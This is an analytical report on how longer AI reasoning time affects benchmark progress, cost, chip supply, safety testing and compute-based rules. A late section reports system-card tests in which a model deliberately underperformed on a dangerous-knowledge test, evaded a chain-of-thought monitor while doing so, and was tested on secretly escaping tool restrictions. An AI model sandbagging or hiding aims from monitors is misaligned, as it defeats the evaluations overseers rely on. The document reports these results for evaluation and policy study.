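The logit, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), accounts for the 100% limit on scores. If its yearly rise at a fixed cost (c) is much smaller than its overall yearly rise (b), much of the apparent progress went together with higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, c was about half of b. At that ratio, if the logit rose by 1 a year overall, a score of 50% would reach 73% after a year. At a fixed cost, the logit would rise by 0.5 and the score would reach only 62%.

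The cost of running the best models on the benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. A benchmark's questions stay the same from year to year, so higher spending on them is also higher relative to what a human would charge to answer them. The GPQA result is therefore evidence of the kind of growth Greenblatt expects to run into a cost limit.

Higher spending affected results much less on AIME and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that these tasks benefited from reinforcement learning that didn't directly make answers more expensive. The AIME result and Ord's 92% on similar questions can both be right if longer thinking produced the first jump and later models then used their tokens better. Ord measured one early step from a conventional model to a reasoning model, while the new estimate covers many models over 19 months.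 The software result is weak evidence because it comes from only 19 models.

Cost is also an imperfect measure of how long a model thinks. Larger models cost more per token, so some of the progress that came with higher spending was due to model size. Token prices have generally fallen, so a newer model can think for longer at the same cost. Some of the progress at a fixed cost can therefore still come from longer thinking.

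### Progress without any written reasoning

Models have also improved when they can't write out any reasoning. Redwood Research tested models without a chain of thought and found that GPT-5.5 could handle questions that take humans about three minutes, and that this time horizon doubles about once a year. With written reasoning, time horizons double about every six months, or faster according to METR's more recent estimates.

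Over two years, these rates mean a fourfold increase without written reasoning and a sixteenfold increase with it, so the first is half as large on a logarithmic scale. The growth without written reasoning can't come from longer chains of thought, so models must also be getting better at thinking within the network. Epoch AI notes that this trend doesn't seem to come from reinforcement learning itself and may depend partly on larger models.

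The other half cannot simply be attributed to longer thinking. Redwood used short questions, while METR's tasks are mostly software projects that require tools. Doubling from 1.5 to 3 minutes of human time may also be easier or harder than doubling from 2 to 4 hours. A model that makes fewer mistakes within the network also makes fewer in each step of a long chain, so part of the faster growth with written reasoning comes from better reasoning within the network.

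### Has longer thinking mattered less since 2025?

The case that longer thinking drove progress is strongest for the step from conventional to reasoning models and for record results in mathematics. We can't calculate the cost of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof as a share of the human cost, because no human had solved the problem, but a small budget would almost certainly not have been enough.

For benchmarks and everyday tasks, comparisons between recent reasoning models suggest that progress comes more from better training than from longer thinking. When McFadyen and colleagues gave models from different generations the same token limits, the newer ones mostly scored higher. Larger limits can't explain that improvement, though the newer models may have thought productively for longer within the same limit. GPT-5.2's low token use on FrontierMath is evidence that at least some gains remain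 when models think for less time.

Comparing commercial models can't separate the causes any further, because each release changes the training data, model size and reinforcement learning at once. An AI company could separate them by saving copies of a single model at several stages of reinforcement learning and testing each copy at several token budgets. Higher scores at the same budget would measure the direct benefit of training, and gains at larger budgets would show how much of the benefit users can get only by paying for longer thinking. Ord has called for this comparison between generations of reasoning models, but outsiders lack the data to make it.

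## Can thinking time keep growing?

If thinking time rises tenfold a year, 200 minutes becomes about 33 hours after one year, 14 days after two and 139 days after three. The longest runs could keep growing at this rate for another year or two, but the usual wait for an answer almost certainly won't, because users' patience doesn't grow that fast.

| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
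|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | 200 min | 33 hours | 14 days | 139 days |
| Output tokens at 50 per second | 600,000 | 6 million | 60 million | 600 million |
| Cost at $60 per million output tokens | $36 | $360 | $3,600 | $36,000 |

The price comes from Epoch AI's estimate that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 and also covers the much larger amount of text that a coding agent reads. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend that much on tokens each day, enough to keep one agent writing around the clock. Even the 139-day run would cost no more than 300 hours of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. Money therefore doesn't limit a single chain of thought, but it matters more for large teams of agents and for companies that answer millions of questions a day.

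### Is the cost of thinking a lasting burden?

Unlike training, thinking requires computation for every answer. Ord points out in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the computation used to train the first reasoning models, while most of their headline results needed around 30 times as much computation per answer.

Ord expects companies to have to get most further gains from longer thinking, because the alternative, more reinforcement learning, is becoming unaffordable. In his illustration, the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 raised total training costs by only about 9%, because reinforcement learning was still tiny compared with pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 1 + 1 to 1 + 10. Later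 tenfold increases multiply the total by almost ten.

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the cost of any given AI ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. It falls because developers train small models on the reasoning of large ones, models learn to reason more briefly, and chips and software improve. If the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model charged $50,000, then at the faster rate the price would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 used fewer tokens than o4-mini, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. That drop took eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold a year.

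Gundlach and colleagues measured the same trend on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by their price, so a model that was cheap per token but wrote ten times as much got no undue credit. The results below cover the models that offered the best score for their price:

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price for the same score | 90% confidence interval |
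|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The software result is too uncertain to rule out a price increase. Prices also fell unevenly on GPQA Diamond, by a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores and 1.7 for the lowest. Among open models, better algorithms cut prices about threefold a year, after an adjustment for cheaper hardware. The decline seems to have continued in 2026. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises a newer Epoch AI report, which found that the price of a given level of performance was falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology.

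Over the same period, however, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. If a result at the frontier costs $1,000 today, at these rates the same result would cost $100 to $200 next year, while a result at the new frontier would cost $3,000 to $18,000. Epoch AI is right about the first price, and Ord is right about the second. The second trend is less certain because it is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

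The dispute therefore depends on whether buyers want a fixed level of ability or the best available. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two software engineers. One checks an agent's code after each stretch of work that would take a human a few hours, and wants fewer errors per stretch. The other wants the agent to complete ever longer tasks. The agent's success rate on the first engineer's stretches can't exceed 100%, so cheap models eventually come close enough. Task length has no such limit, so the second engineer keeps gaining from larger budgets.

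Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with an upper limit, the gap between a rich developer and a poor one eventually closes, even if the rich one's computation grows at a faster exponential rate. Without an upper limit, and under a mild condition on the measure's shape, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log(computation)), which is extremely slow. Measures such as time horizons grow much faster.

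Whether one model is catching up with another can even depend on how the gap is measured. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computation halves the error rate, which starts at 50%. One developer's effective computation grows tenfold a year and another's grows a hundredfold. After one year, their error rates are 25% and 12.5%. After five, they are about 1.6% and 0.05%. The gap has shrunk from 12.5 percentage points to 1.5, but the model with less computation now makes 32 times as many errors as the other, up from twice as many. The ratio probably matters more in long tasks, where one unnoticed error can ruin the result, so users with very long tasks have a reason to keep paying for frontier models.

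Epoch AI's reply has limits. Very small models may never handle general agent work, however well developers train them. Models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle and tend to do unusually well on benchmarks, so the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score may exaggerate how fast real work gets cheaper.

### How long can anyone wait?

In the 2025 interview excerpted in *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown raised a second concern besides cost, which was clock time. He said OpenAI's models thought for about 15 minutes at that point, and his team wanted to reach hours, days or longer. Researchers can test a change quickly when answers take minutes. If an answer takes three weeks, each round of testing takes at least as long:

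| Time per answer | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days | 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most rounds of testing in a year, one after another | 175,000 | 2,900 | 122 | 17 |

Researchers can run many experiments at once, but they often need the result of one before they can choose the next. Brown considered this perhaps the strongest argument that advanced AI is still a long way off. The delay is worse in fields such as drug discovery, where researchers must wait for patients to age to learn whether a drug extends life.

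The usual way to shorten the delay is to run agents in parallel, which is somewhat less efficient. When Brown spoke to Patel in September 2026, he compared this to a founder hiring a team because one person would take too long. But if a tenth of a 139-day task has to be done in sequence, the task will take at least about 14 days, however many agents work on it.

The extrapolation becomes hard to sustain soon after its third year because each run would take too long. A fourth tenfold increase would bring thinking time to 3.8 years. A run that finished in December 2030 would have to start in early 2027, and its model would be almost four years out of date when the answer arrived.

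Progress in AI also makes very long runs a poor choice. Suppose that a task takes T years with today's model and that the time needed falls by a factor of g each year. Someone who waits w years before starting will finish after

total time = w + T ÷ gʷ

If T is 300 days and g is 10, a run started now takes 300 days, while waiting about 100 days for a better model and then starting takes about 260 days in total. Waiting leads to an earlier finish whenever T is longer than 1 ÷ ln(g) years, which is 159 days for g = 10 and 332 days for g = 3. A scaffold can partly avoid the problem by switching models during the run, as OpenAI did while its agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, but a single chain of thought can't switch models partway through.

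### Why do long attempts slow down training?

Reinforcement learning updates a model after each batch of attempts, and in the simplest arrangement, the update has to wait for the slowest one. The table shows what this would mean for a hypothetical training run of 1,000 steps with a fixed supply of 600 billion tokens, again at 50 tokens per second:

| Length of each attempt | 20 min | 200 min | 2,000 min |
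|---|---|---|---|
| Time for 1,000 steps, without the updates | 14 days | 139 days | 3.8 years |
| Attempts that 600 billion tokens allow | 10 million | 1 million | 100,000 |

In reinforcement learning, each attempt typically earns one score, whether it has 60,000 tokens or 6 million. Making attempts ten times longer therefore yields about a tenth as much feedback for the same computation. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning already gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training, where the model learns from every token of text. Gundlach and colleagues add that expensive runs also slow down the rest of development, because developers have to run the model to test whether a change helped.

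Developers can reduce these problems in several ways. They can update the model while slow attempts are still running, although those attempts then come from an outdated version. They can score intermediate steps, or train on short stretches of work joined by summaries, as in *Reasoning Cache*. If compute extrapolation works well, they can also train on shorter tasks than users will eventually set.

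### Did growth in reasoning training slow down?

In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI forecast that reasoning training, the reinforcement learning stage that teaches models to reason, would soon be unable to keep growing rapidly. OpenAI had used ten times as much compute on this stage for o3 as for o1, released four months earlier. Josh You expected that, at that pace, reasoning training would use as much compute as the largest training runs in perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute overall, about fourfold a year.

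It was hard to tell how much computing reinforcement learning already used. Epoch AI had estimated that DeepSeek's R1 used about 6 × 10²³ operations for it, at a cost of around $1 million. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10²³ and Microsoft's small Phi-4-reasoning fewer than 10²⁰, but both had first been trained on examples written by other reasoning models. The largest training runs exceeded 10²⁶ operations in total. If reinforcement learning grew tenfold every four months from R1's level, while the largest runs grew fourfold a year from 10²⁶, it would catch up with them in about 11 months.

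The R1 estimate, which assumes about 2 trillion tokens of attempts, may be too high. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero generated 512 answers per step over 10,400 steps, which is at most about 0.2 trillion tokens given the maximum answer length. R1 went through further stages, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. If the estimate were ten times too high, catching up would take about five months longer.

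At least one company reached this point sooner. Ord notes that a chart xAI showed at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning had used about as much computation as pre-training. If so, reinforcement learning took roughly half of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 400 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached this point but were probably close.

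Companies kept increasing the computation they used for reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in the SemiAnalysis newsletter in January that this was producing major gains. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing blog post and therefore a weak source, reports that the coding company Cursor used more computation for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than went into pre-training the base model.

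No public data exist on reinforcement learning compute since then, so the predicted slowdown rests on arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A company that spends half its training compute on reinforcement learning could raise that share to 90%, but this would multiply reinforcement learning compute by only 1.8, and it could do so only once. At fivefold growth in total training compute, Ord's next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would take a little over a year, compared with four months between o1 and o3. The first part of You's forecast was therefore about right or even slightly cautious, and the second is probably right.

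Progress in reasoning models has not slowed so far, though it might once compute growth does. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, higher than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra predicted, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Progress might also continue despite slower compute growth, since better data and algorithms might matter more than computation.

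The forecast also noted that companies may need to pay for many experiments besides the final run to find training methods that work. Epoch AI later found that final training runs made up a minority of research compute at all three companies it examined, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Longer attempts raise the cost of the experiments as well as the final run.

### Can runs get longer while tasks get faster?

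Better training also reduces the thinking a task needs. Ord's comparisons of OpenAI models suggest that o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, and GPT-5 about a third as many as o3. If all three generated tokens at the same speed, a task that took o1 20 minutes would take o3 about 7 minutes and GPT-5 about 2. Anthropic also made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, and GPT-5.5 uses fewer tokens than GPT-5.4.

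The longest useful run can grow at the same time, because newer models can attempt tasks that older ones couldn't do at all. McFadyen and colleagues found some models still improving at the largest budgets, and they warn that tests with small budgets may increasingly miss what new models can do.

Combining the two effects gives a rough forecast that doesn't depend on record runs. Time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, and by UK AISI's power law, tasks ten times as long need 5 to 10 times as many tokens. If newer models also need a third as many tokens for the same task each year, then

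growth in thinking time = (5 to 10) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7 to 3.3 times a year

If the saving were ninefold a year, as the two steps from o1 to GPT-5 suggest, thinking time at the horizon would stay about the same or fall. The power law comes from the fewest tokens any model needed, mostly on tasks much shorter than a week, so it may not hold for longer ones. Even so, tenfold growth in horizons doesn't require tenfold growth in thinking time.

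### Are there enough chips?

The world's supply of AI computing is growing fast, but by less than tenfold a year. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) reports that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure uses an index from *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

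A growing number of tasks must share this capacity. If it grows 4.6-fold and the number of tasks doubles, the average task can use at most 2.3 times as many tokens, assuming the same model and text length. For the average to rise tenfold, the number of tasks would have to fall by more than half. More efficient models relax the limit, but they also lead to new uses.

Demand for tokens has grown faster than supply. In May 2026, Epoch AI projected that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce would grow 3.4-fold a year, against roughly tenfold growth in demand. Google processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, seven times as many as a year earlier, according to the references in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). That growth was sharply slower than the previous year's, which was almost 50-fold. Anthropic has responded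 to high demand by cutting users' quotas at peak hours.

Long runs are especially demanding because the chips must keep intermediate results for all the earlier text in memory. For Kimi K2.6, these take up about 280 megabytes at 8,500 tokens and 8.4 gigabytes at 256,000. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's latest chips worldwide could have produced 20 billion output tokens per second in late 2025 if each request had 8,000 tokens of input. With 16 times as much input, or 128,000 tokens per request, they could have produced only 500 million per second, a fortieth as many.

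Memory is also scarce. It accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK Hynix is a leading supplier, expects the shortage to last until 2030.

Spending may not close the gap either. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dylan Patel* (2026), SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel put this year's investment at a little over $1 trillion and said he expects more than $2 trillion in 2028, growth of about 40% a year. If each dollar also buys 30% to 40% more computing every year, the capacity added annually would not quite double each year, slower than the current 2.5-fold growth. The largest developers can still grow faster by taking a bigger share of that capacity. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, and about a third of the capacity coming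 online this year goes to OpenAI and Anthropic.

More chips do little to speed up a single chain of thought. To write each token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes per second, so reading all 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6 takes at least 0.87 milliseconds. With the inefficiencies that Epoch AI measured, each token takes about 8 milliseconds, which gives roughly 125 tokens per second. Speculative decoding might triple that speed. At 375 tokens per second, the 139-day run would still take 18 or 19 days. The newer GB300 rack has 50% more computing power but reads memory no faster.

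Large teams of agents face a different limit. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models. The table scales up the Navier–Stokes run at GPT-6 Astra's current price for output:

| Size of the run | Agents | Cost of output | Share of all frontier agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 10,000 | $6.5 million | 0.006–0.03% |
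| 10 times as large | 100,000 | $65 million | 0.06–0.3% |
| 100 times as large | 1 million | $650 million | 0.6–3% |
| 1,000 times as large | 10 million | $6.5 billion | 6–30% |

A single problem could therefore use ten or a hundred times as much computation without taking up all the world's chips. A thousandfold increase would compete for chips with much of the other work that frontier models do.

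### What to expect by the end of 2027

The typical wait for a hard question in a mode like ChatGPT Pro will probably still be 5 to 30 minutes. This assumes that providers keep using some of their efficiency gains to answer faster, as the fall from about 23 minutes to 10 suggests. Scarce capacity gives them good reason to do so. The main uncertainty is how people will use AI. If most of them start giving it whole projects to work on overnight, a typical task could take hours even as answers to ordinary questions get faster.

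The longest runs will probably last days for a single released model and weeks or months for scaffolds. A user logged a 470-minute run for GPT-5.4. Threefold growth would bring that to about one day, and tenfold growth to a little over three days. GPT-5.4 is no longer a recent model, so the record is probably longer already. Further growth depends on models being able to carry their findings through many summaries and notice their own mistakes. A run of more than about five months would often finish sooner if its owner waited and started it on a better model, so tenfold growth is unlikely to last beyond 2029.

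Total compute per task will probably grow slowly on average and much faster for the largest runs. With capacity growing three- to fivefold a year and more tasks sharing it, average use per task probably won't much more than double each year. A record run ten times the size of the Navier–Stokes effort is plausible, because a company that wants to solve a famous problem can afford $65 million. A run a hundred times the size would need much cheaper tokens or an unusually valuable answer. Both would require 100,000 or a million agents to work together productively, and nobody has published evidence that they can.

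## What does longer thinking change for safety tests and compute rules?

If a model can do more when given more compute to think, a safety test with a small compute budget can miss what a well-funded user could get it to do. Rules that single out models by their training compute can also miss some of this ability, because longer thinking adds ability without further training. But these rules are still partly useful, because a model's training limits how much longer thinking can add.

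### Which budget should a safety test use?

Before releasing a new model, leading developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Each company has its own policy for these tests, often called a "preparedness framework" or "responsible scaling policy". If a model reaches a certain level of ability, the company adds safeguards.

Brown told No Priors that many of these policies date from around the time of ChatGPT's release, when the budget for a task hardly affected what a model could do. GPT-3 could do little more with $10 million than with $1, while a current model can do much more with $10,000 than with $10, and more again with $10 million. Most policies still don't specify which budget a test should use.

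Testing at the largest budget is rarely practical. The table shows the cost of a hypothetical test with 50 tasks and ten attempts at each:

| Budget per attempt | $10 | $10,000 | $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the whole test | $5,000 | $5 million | $5 billion |

Long test runs also take too much time. The only way to be sure what a model can do in six months is to run it for six months, but Brown said that OpenAI releases a new model every two or three months. Competition discourages companies from delaying a release to run longer tests.

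An ability can therefore go unnoticed even in a public model. After OpenAI announced its disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, other people got the answer from GPT-5.5, which was already available, by asking it to list possible strategies and then telling it to explore a promising one. They already knew that a disproof existed, which made the search much easier. Brown guessed that a general scaffold that tried every strategy would have cost $1,000 to $100,000. If he is right, a test limited to $10 per task would have missed an ability that a small research group could afford to find.

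The cost of using an AI ability also falls over time. Brown estimated that the cost of this disproof falls 10- to 100-fold with each new model. At the slower rate, a $100,000 cost would fall to $1,000 after two releases, or four to six months. At the faster of Epoch AI's rates for AI abilities in general, tenfold a year, the same drop would take two years. In either case, testing with a large budget gives early warning of what many more people will soon be able to afford.

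### Can testers project results to larger budgets?

Brown's idea of extending a curve of performance against compute beyond the tested budget would also apply to safety tests. He points out that scores in UK AISI's tests rose gradually up to 100 million tokens. In the abstract of his 2026 talk, he also calls for preparedness frameworks to account for "realistic high-compute use".

Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of a set of dangerous tasks at $10, 15% at $100 and 20% at $1,000. If each further tenfold increase in spending also adds 5 points, it will succeed on 40% at $10 million. If each adds 2.5 points, the figure is 30%, and if each adds 10 points, it is 60%. If further spending adds nothing, the figure stays at 20%. The developer should report a range, because the three measurements are consistent with all of these cases.

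Projections are easiest for repeated attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts risks across far more requests than it tests. It estimates the probability that each request produces a dangerous response, then bases its forecast on the largest of these probabilities. Estimating probabilities matters because a small test can easily miss a rare success. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 100 attempts will probably all fail, but 1,000 will probably include a success.

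One long run is harder to forecast, because each step builds on earlier ones. Tillman thinks having to extrapolate to larger compute budgets makes testing for dangerous abilities much harder. A curve that rises up to the largest tested budget might flatten soon afterwards or keep rising through another thousandfold increase. Averages can also hide sudden jumps on single tasks, as they did in *EdgeBench*. Such a jump can matter more than the average, because one successful cyberattack could do serious damage.

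### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

In February 2026, Google announced an upgrade to its specialised reasoning mode in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Google published no safety results at the time, although it had released the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) for an earlier version.

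Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that companies shouldn't escape scrutiny by disclosing nothing. Google said that the upgrade did not require a new assessment under its safety framework, but that it had run extra tests and would share them. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger thezvi called both the argument and the delay unacceptable.

Brown thought the critics were missing the larger problem. He wrote that anyone willing to build a scaffold that used even more computation could already go far beyond Deep Think. If developers routinely tested what a model could do with, say, $1,000 and a very good scaffold, the release of Deep Think would probably have made little difference to safety.

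thezvi replied that safety tests were necessary either way. If Google's scaffold was no better than what users could build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a similar scaffold before its release. If it was better, it needed its own tests. Building a good scaffold also takes skill, so a company that sells one makes the extra ability available to many more people.

The February version of Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, not Gemini 3 Pro as Brown and thezvi had both assumed, and Google now labels that version *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on the puzzles without Deep Think, so 46 of the 53.5 points gained came with the new model and only 7.5 with the extra thinking. The case is therefore poor evidence for Brown's view that a scaffold could have given users the same abilities, though his argument about budgets doesn't depend on it.

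Later safety results also suggest that more thinking doesn't always mean more danger. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation focused on Deep Think. On cybersecurity tasks, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it once the testers accounted for cost. Even with a lot of computation, Deep Think showed no greater ability. Cost matters to Google's assessment because the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) models cyber risk as a reduction in the cost of an attack. But the model card doesn't give the budgets, so outsiders can't judge how far the testers pushed the model.

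OpenAI had faced a similar choice in 2025 with "gpt-5-thinking-pro", which the *GPT-5 System Card* describes as the standard thinking model with parallel test-time compute. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations for that setting because it considered the standard model's results a good enough guide.

### What do developers and UK AISI do about budgets?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls its evaluations a lower bound on what the model can do and warns that longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more. It breaks down some results by reasoning effort and estimated cost. It also reports how well the model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards as the attacker gets more tries, counting a single harmful answer as a failure.

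A larger thinking budget can't raise a model's test score once it has reached the maximum. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which has 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, even at the lowest effort tested. OpenAI suspects that earlier exposure to some of the flaws inflated the score. On a newer set of flaws, Astra still succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. OpenAI classified Astra as "Critical", the highest risk level for cybersecurity.

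More computation also won't reveal an ability that a model deliberately hides. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught less than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Longer chains of thought can make hidden aims easier to spot. In another test, OpenAI gave Astra a secret instruction to escape the restrictions on its tools while it did ordinary coding. At higher effort, Astra was more likely to mention the secret task and hid it from the chain-of-thought monitor less often. But newer models can also reason with less writing. UK AISI estimated that Astra, without a chain of thought, succeeded 50% of the time on contest mathematics problems that take people 31 minutes, up from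 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make this estimate too high.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is less specific about budgets. It promises "appropriate" scaffolding and inference compute but gives no figure. Google accepts that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do, and that its tests should err on the side of caution. It looks for major changes in ability when it finishes a post-training run, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. A new mode that only makes an existing model think for longer involves no such run, so these checks may not catch it.

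UK AISI has changed its methods the most. It tests frontier models at several compute budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports how reliably they succeed at each. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that more computation no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. This would help testers distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that ran out of tokens. UK AISI is developing ways to forecast results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones, but it still lists the accuracy of these forecasts as an open question.

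### Can longer thinking get around limits on training?

Some rules apply to a model because of the computation used to train it, whatever its test results. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set one such threshold at 10²⁵ operations. MIRI's Technical Governance Team has proposed much stricter limits in an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence:

- Above 10²² operations, developers would have to declare a training run and get approval.
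- Above 10²³, the agreement would ban post-training runs.
- Above 10²⁴, it would ban training runs altogether.

By Epoch AI's estimate, DeepSeek's R1 used about six times the post-training limit for its reinforcement learning.

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord gives two reasons why longer thinking could weaken rules based on training compute. A developer could stay below the limit in training and compensate with more computation when people use the model. A developer could also have a model think at length, train a new model on the best results and repeat the process. In the technical report version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord warns that the second method could make the most advanced systems less visible to outsiders.

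The test-time compute needed for the first route rises quickly. In an analysis written during a fellowship at MIRI, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla estimates that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 25 times as much test-time compute. In the analysis's main example, the increase is only about 14 times. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Both figures are within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of 10 to 100 times.

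If the same rate held across a thousandfold cut in training, test-time compute would have to rise about 3,000-fold at 14 times per tenfold cut, or 16,000-fold at 25 times. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores level off before test-time compute rises that much, so a model with little training can't catch up just by thinking longer. This is the best argument for keeping the thresholds, but it is limited because Ruiloba Portilla compared different models on benchmarks and didn't test large teams of agents. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run suggests that such teams can use far more tokens than these benchmarks require.

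The exchange rate between training compute and thinking time also depends on the task, so a regulator can't convert one into the other at a single fixed rate. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model used nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, a test of work with tools, the smaller model gained more.

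Ord's second route is harder to rule out. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 100 trillion tokens of reasoning, and its developer keeps the best 1 trillion to train a model of the same size. Generating the reasoning takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Training takes about three times as much computation per token, or 6 × 10²³ operations in total. A rule that counted only the training run would leave out 97% of the computation, and that run would fall below MIRI's limit of 10²⁴.

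This route is also getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla calculated that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year, though the result varied enormously with the method. The data showed signs that the conditions for the full cycle were in place, but no direct evidence that companies were running it.

Better training methods also weaken the thresholds, even without longer thinking. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with no more than 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning. backslashN considers this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A commenter replied that Anthropic's most capable models may have used more, and that the effect depends on how much computation the most dangerous abilities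 require.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based on pre-training loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other measurements. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It doesn't change with thinking time either, so a limit on loss alone would miss both.

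Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose that companies record all their computing by purpose, including what models use inside the company. In one of their examples, a slowdown cuts the share of computing used for research into new capabilities from 66% to 20%. These records would cover long research runs that a training threshold misses, but auditors would have to verify what each run was for. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method can't withstand determined cheating without additional checks.

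### Do long runs rule out sudden self-improvement?

Brown considers an overnight "intelligence explosion" unlikely because models need long runs to do their best work. In this scenario, which some forecasts describe, a model discovers how to improve itself and each improvement immediately leads to the next. But if a discovery takes weeks of thinking or experiments, the next one can't follow within minutes. Brown expects a more gradual acceleration, limited by whatever remains slow. For example, if AI makes 90% of research 100 times faster and the rest stays the same, research overall speeds up only about ninefold.

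Brown also doubts that current models can choose good research directions. They made the code for his poker algorithms about 1,000 times faster, but couldn't invent a better algorithm even with plenty of time. He added that each new model is better at this and that a sudden improvement wouldn't surprise him.

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects much faster progress, with AI matching the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He sees the 88-hour Navier–Stokes run as a preview of what will happen in AI research. Mathematics and AI research both reward persistence and combining ideas from different areas, and AI companies care more about whether a method works than whether it leads to a new theory.

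Patel also cites evidence that the acceleration has begun. METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI was probably responsible for most of the gain. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

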